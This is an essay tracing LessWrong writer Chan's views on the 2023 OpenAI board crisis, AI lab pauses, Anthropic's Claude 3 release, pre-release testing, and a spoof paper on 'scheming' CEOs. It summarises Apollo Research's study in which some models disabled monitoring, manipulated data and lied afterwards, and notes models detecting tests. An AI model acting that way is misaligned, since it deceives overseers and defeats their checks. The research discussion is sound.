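One reader asked how surprised alignment researchers were, reasoning that if people at places such as Redwood Research were as shocked as outsiders, little information might be passing between them and OpenAI. Another commenter replied that almost everyone at OpenAI seemed surprised too, so the researchers' surprise didn't indicate how much information the two groups shared.

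The reply was right. Sutskever testified that, before sending the memo to the three directors, he had shown it to nobody else at OpenAI except possibly Murati. She learned of the decision to fire Altman only the night before. WilmerHale found that the board gave key stakeholders no advance notice. So few people knew of the plan that even very close ties between researchers and the company would not have revealed it. Toner or McCauley may have confided in someone, or complaints about Altman's honesty may already have been circulating among researchers, but no one has produced evidence of either.

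The same secrecy limits the thread's use as evidence. Its readers had no access to the memo, and much of what reached them came from people with a side to defend. One reader noticed at the time that the reports of Altman's possible return seemed to come from his supporters, with no sign that the board agreed. The comments are good evidence of what was publicly known that weekend, and of how divided people worried about AI were over whether to celebrate. Testimony given years later is better evidence of the directors' motives, despite its gaps and the witnesses' grudges. The comments also don't show what people who stayed out of the argument thought, including Chan, who started the thread.

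## What Chan has written about AI companies and their chief executives since

### Planning for a pause

On 23 December 2023, about a month after OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, Chan commented on *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a LessWrong post that used the staff revolt in its argument. The post is about conditional pauses, in which an AI company stops training more capable models when it reaches a danger point it set in advance, and starts again only when its safety measures have caught up.

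Chan admitted to knowing almost nothing about how AI companies are run, and assumed that the leading ones had basically no plans for a pause. In Chan's view, a sudden pause would disrupt the work of the people who build a company's best models. Managers would have to move many senior staff into other roles, and some people might have nothing to do or lose their jobs. Chan "wouldn't be surprised" by a backlash as large as the one over Altman's firing, because OpenAI's employees, and to some extent those at other companies, now knew that they could threaten to leave together for competitors.

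The staff who work on capabilities also tend to have high status and long-standing connections, so they could rally the rest of the company. If they left, they would take their skills and inside knowledge to a rival that had not paused. A company that foresees this has a strong incentive never to pause. If it pauses anyway, its former employees may push other companies into the danger it was trying to avoid.

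The author proposed remedies including early warning, an up-to-date restructuring plan, paid leave for unhappy staff and pause agreements between companies. A commenter added that companies should pay people mainly in money that would keep its value in a pause, since shares in future profits would not. OpenAI's staff held such shares in November 2023, when Altman's dismissal endangered their share sale.

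Chan strongly agreed that a pause would probably go badly if the company had not planned what its staff would do during it. Chan added, as a nitpick, that Anthropic had made no public statement about its plans as far as Chan knew, but that its responsible scaling policy, which ties the company's safeguards to how dangerous its models are, committed it to "proactively plan for a pause in scaling". Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop training, or to hold back a finished model for a long time, while it put security and other measures in place. Someone who wrote as a member of Anthropic replied that the company had discussed what it would do, and that a pause would be stressful mainly because of whatever had made it necessary.

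Chan's comment does not mention Altman or the board. Chan agreed that companies need to plan for their staff, which someone could believe whether they supported or opposed the dismissal. The post also overstates the similarity to OpenAI. Nearly everyone at OpenAI wanted a particular person back, whereas a pause would mostly disrupt researchers. Another commenter pointed out that people who keep servers running or clean data largely don't care what the servers and data are for, and that software companies reorganise all the time.

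Many employees have since asked for slower development. In 2026 more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. DW11 (2026) noted in *DW11's Shortform* that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta had signed it but no chief executive had. The letter weakens the worry about a staff revolt but doesn't remove it, because signing a letter is much easier than sitting out a pause while competitors carry on.

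### Anthropic and the frontier

Chan's post linking to the March 2024 release of Claude 3 contains more of Chan's own judgement than the post about Altman. Chan wrote that several people had noticed a change in Anthropic's stance on race dynamics, the pressure competing companies put on one another to move faster. These people had understood that Anthropic did not want to advance the state of the art, but it was now presenting Claude 3 as better than OpenAI's GPT-4.

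A reader then pointed Chan to a footnote in which Anthropic qualified its numbers. Chan looked up the results for a newer version of GPT-4 and compared them with those of Claude 3 Opus, the largest version of Claude 3. The newer GPT-4 scored higher on every benchmark with results for both. Chan concluded that Claude 3 was "arguably not pushing the frontier on LLM development".

The commenters also disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. One had heard people at or close to the company say things like "We won't advance the state of the art", but had never asked for specifics. In March, as in December, Chan focused on what the company had put in writing, and held that its safety policy was the only explicit limit on its scaling. Chan also doubted that Anthropic's leaders would promise to stay behind the frontier. If Chan was right, Anthropic broke no formal commitment by releasing Claude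 3, though people who had relied on the informal remarks had some reason to feel misled.

The benchmarks do not show whether Claude 3 made the race worse, because a company can put pressure on its rivals without moving the frontier by much. The same commenter thought Opus was only slightly better than the best published GPT-4, but that even a slight or perceived lead could take a lot of business from OpenAI. After a few hours of using Opus, Chan, writing as LawrenceC, agreed that it was slightly better and expected to switch from ChatGPT to Claude.

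The thread still comes up in arguments about whether to trust AI companies. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) cited it as an early case of a company's actions not matching its words, and argued that people should ignore what the companies say about risk. Chan had not gone nearly that far, and treated a written safety policy as a real but narrow limit. Chan also thought the model was less of a leap than the announcement suggested.

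### Opinions Chan held back

Also in March 2024, Chan published a list of views that had changed. Chan now considered governance solutions necessary, but chose to leave some beliefs about scaling labs off the list. Elsewhere, Chan declined to say things that might annoy METR. Chan's ties to METR are enough to explain that tact, but they don't show what Chan thought of OpenAI's board.

Both remarks are about what Chan was willing to publish on other occasions, and neither explains why Chan wrote nothing about the dismissal. Chan had been willing to argue publicly about scaling labs on 22 November 2023, before the crisis was over. Chan may have had no firm view of the dismissal, or no time to write one down.

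Chan kept writing about OpenAI when there were facts to add. Later in 2024, Chan told other users that someone who had left OpenAI had not signed a non-disclosure agreement a week after leaving, and so probably never had.

Late that year, back at METR, Chan commented on how much testers can learn from examining a company's models before release. Getting a model to do something dangerous proves that it can, but failing to do so proves much less, because testers cannot try every prompt and the public will try many more. Chan suggested giving testers an advantage over ordinary users, such as a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse requests. OpenAI had done this in its early tests of biological risk, but Chan wrote that it was rare "for a variety of practical and economic reasons". Chan also thought that companies probably use new models internally before these tests.

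Chan's concern about control is more practical than that of the OpenAI directors in 2023, who thought their chief executive was misinforming them. Chan argued that a company and its overseers may not learn what a model can do even from honest tests, and that outside testers depend on the company for access. METR, for example, received an earlier version of OpenAI's o1 than the one OpenAI released.

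### A spoof paper about chief executives

Chan's longest piece about the people who run AI companies is *Not a Paper* (LawrenceC, 2026), a joke posted on LessWrong on 28 April 2026. It consists of fragments of an imaginary research paper called "Frontier Lab CEOs are Capable of In-Context Scheming". It was popular enough for an audio feed that takes only posts that have at least 125 karma or that LessWrong has selected as especially good.

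The title copies *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, by Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, which the testing organisation Apollo Research published in December 2024. Scheming is when an AI covertly pursues a goal at odds with its overseers'. In a talk about the paper, Meinke included hiding "its true capabilities and objectives" in the definition. "In-context" means that the researchers gave the model its goal in the prompt and told it to follow that goal strongly, so it did not need a hidden goal of its own. They ran six tests in which models could act on their own. Some models disabled monitoring systems or manipulated data, and some lied about it afterwards.

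Chan's imaginary researchers instead study "executive misalignment", in which a chief executive's goals and incentives differ from those of the board or of humanity. A chief executive at an ordinary company can serve the board faithfully and still harm everyone else. OpenAI's board in 2023 had a duty to a mission of benefiting all of humanity, so serving the board was supposed to mean serving humanity too.

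The researchers propose three threat models, or ways executive misalignment could lead to harm, ordered from the easiest for today's overseers to recognise to the hardest. The three can overlap, and there may be others. The models draw on real work by Joe Carlsmith and by Evan Hubinger and colleagues about AIs that behave well in training so that they can pursue other goals later. A footnote explains that a chief executive's "training" means earlier jobs, MBA programmes, mentoring by the board and media coaching. The human equivalent would be someone who learns over a career to sound like the leader a board wants. Another footnote cites research on why broad goals are dangerous. An agent with very large ambitions has more use for power than one with a small task.

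SAD-ER, the first of the spoof's two evaluations, tests whether six chief executives understand their own situation. They have to recognise their past public statements, understand their responsibilities, work out whether an interviewer is hostile and follow instructions that depend on knowing about themselves. They score 89.3% on average, while AI models with a search tool score 99.2% and 12 of the researchers' contacts score 94.1%. The evaluation is based on a real test, *Me, Myself, and AI*, which has 16 tasks for language models. When the real test came out, the best of 19 models scored 54%, while guessing would score 27.4%. The spoof's researchers worry that their subjects had seen the questions before, and that all six realised someone was testing them, "which is itself a form of situational awareness".

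In the second evaluation, each chief executive spends six hours running a fictional company called OpenMind, with instructions to maximise its long-term success and ensure American dominance in AI. The board presses for a resignation after a safety incident, investors and senior staff disagree about release dates, and an outsider may take over the job. All six behave strategically, for example through selective disclosure and "unprompted board-management". The researchers also give them a supposedly private Signal group chat named "Secret AI Plans", and conclude from it that the subjects broadly know how their behaviour would look.

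This scenario closely resembles November 2023, when OpenAI's board wanted its chief executive out and hired an outsider to replace him. But Chan does not name Altman in setting it up, and the safety incident has no counterpart in the board's stated reasons for dismissing him. The spoof also describes an invented earlier study, which is even closer to how the crisis ended. In it, 16 chief executives must choose between losing power and taking steps such as "disempowering large fractions of the board" or firing senior researchers. All 16 take at least one such step, and 11 do so in every scenario. Chan must have known that most LessWrong readers would think of OpenAI. But the spoof does not retell the dismissal or Altman's return, and Chan takes no side on whether the four directors were right.

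### What the joke is about

The spoof's main target seems to be research on AI models. GradientDissenter, the LessWrong user whom Chan credits with pointing out the imaginary paper, praised the post in the comments for showing "how ridiculous many AI evaluations are" and found even the best test scenarios only slightly more realistic than Chan's. GradientDissenter also defended one method that the spoof imitates, reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. The comment argued that researchers should not ignore this reasoning just because it is incomplete, as a court would not ignore a chief executive's Signal messages just because they leave out some of the executive's reasons.

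Researchers who run these tests share some of the doubts. In *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, Apollo Research conceded that its tests do not cleanly separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. It also expected the most capable models to realise more often that they were being tested, which makes the results less useful. Chan's researchers likewise end by saying that they designed their scenarios to encourage bad behaviour, make no claims about chief executives in real companies, and know of no "concrete, indisputable evidence" of executive misalignment in the real world.

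Other readers took the part about chief executives seriously. One argued that an "aligned" AI would pursue the goals of the company's chief executive, or of whichever politician could coerce the company, and that neither reliably serves the public. This reader suggested not building a superintelligent AI, because voters can reverse a bad tariff at the next election but might not get a second chance with such an AI. A second reader objected that many people besides the chief executive shape a model, including the workers who write its training data, and that their influence can pull it away from the public's interests without serving the chief executive's. A third thought the comparison could be a problem for campaigners, because people on the left already believe that chief executives are misaligned and may conclude that AI is only more of the same. Chan is not known to have replied to any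 of these arguments.

The findings in the spoof are poor evidence of what Chan believes. The models in Apollo's paper schemed, so a parody of it needs chief executives who scheme, whatever its writer thinks of real ones. The idea also seems to have come at least partly from GradientDissenter. Chan's choice of details is better evidence, because the spoof includes a board trying to remove its chief executive, which the parody didn't need. In another of its invented studies, younger chief executives agreed their product "may lead to the end of the world", and the question became less informative as they matured. This is almost certainly a dig at leaders who talk less about the danger now than they used to.

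By April 2026, Chan seems to have thought that the interests of AI chief executives could diverge from those of their boards and the public, and to have expected readers to recognise the problem. That view is mild and common on LessWrong. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, has made the argument seriously. Its members' guesses at the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator, assuming humans keep control of AI, range from 2% to 20%. Chan gives no such estimate. A joke from 2026 also cannot show what Chan thought on the night of the dismissal, two and a half years earlier and before Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had testified about Altman's conduct.
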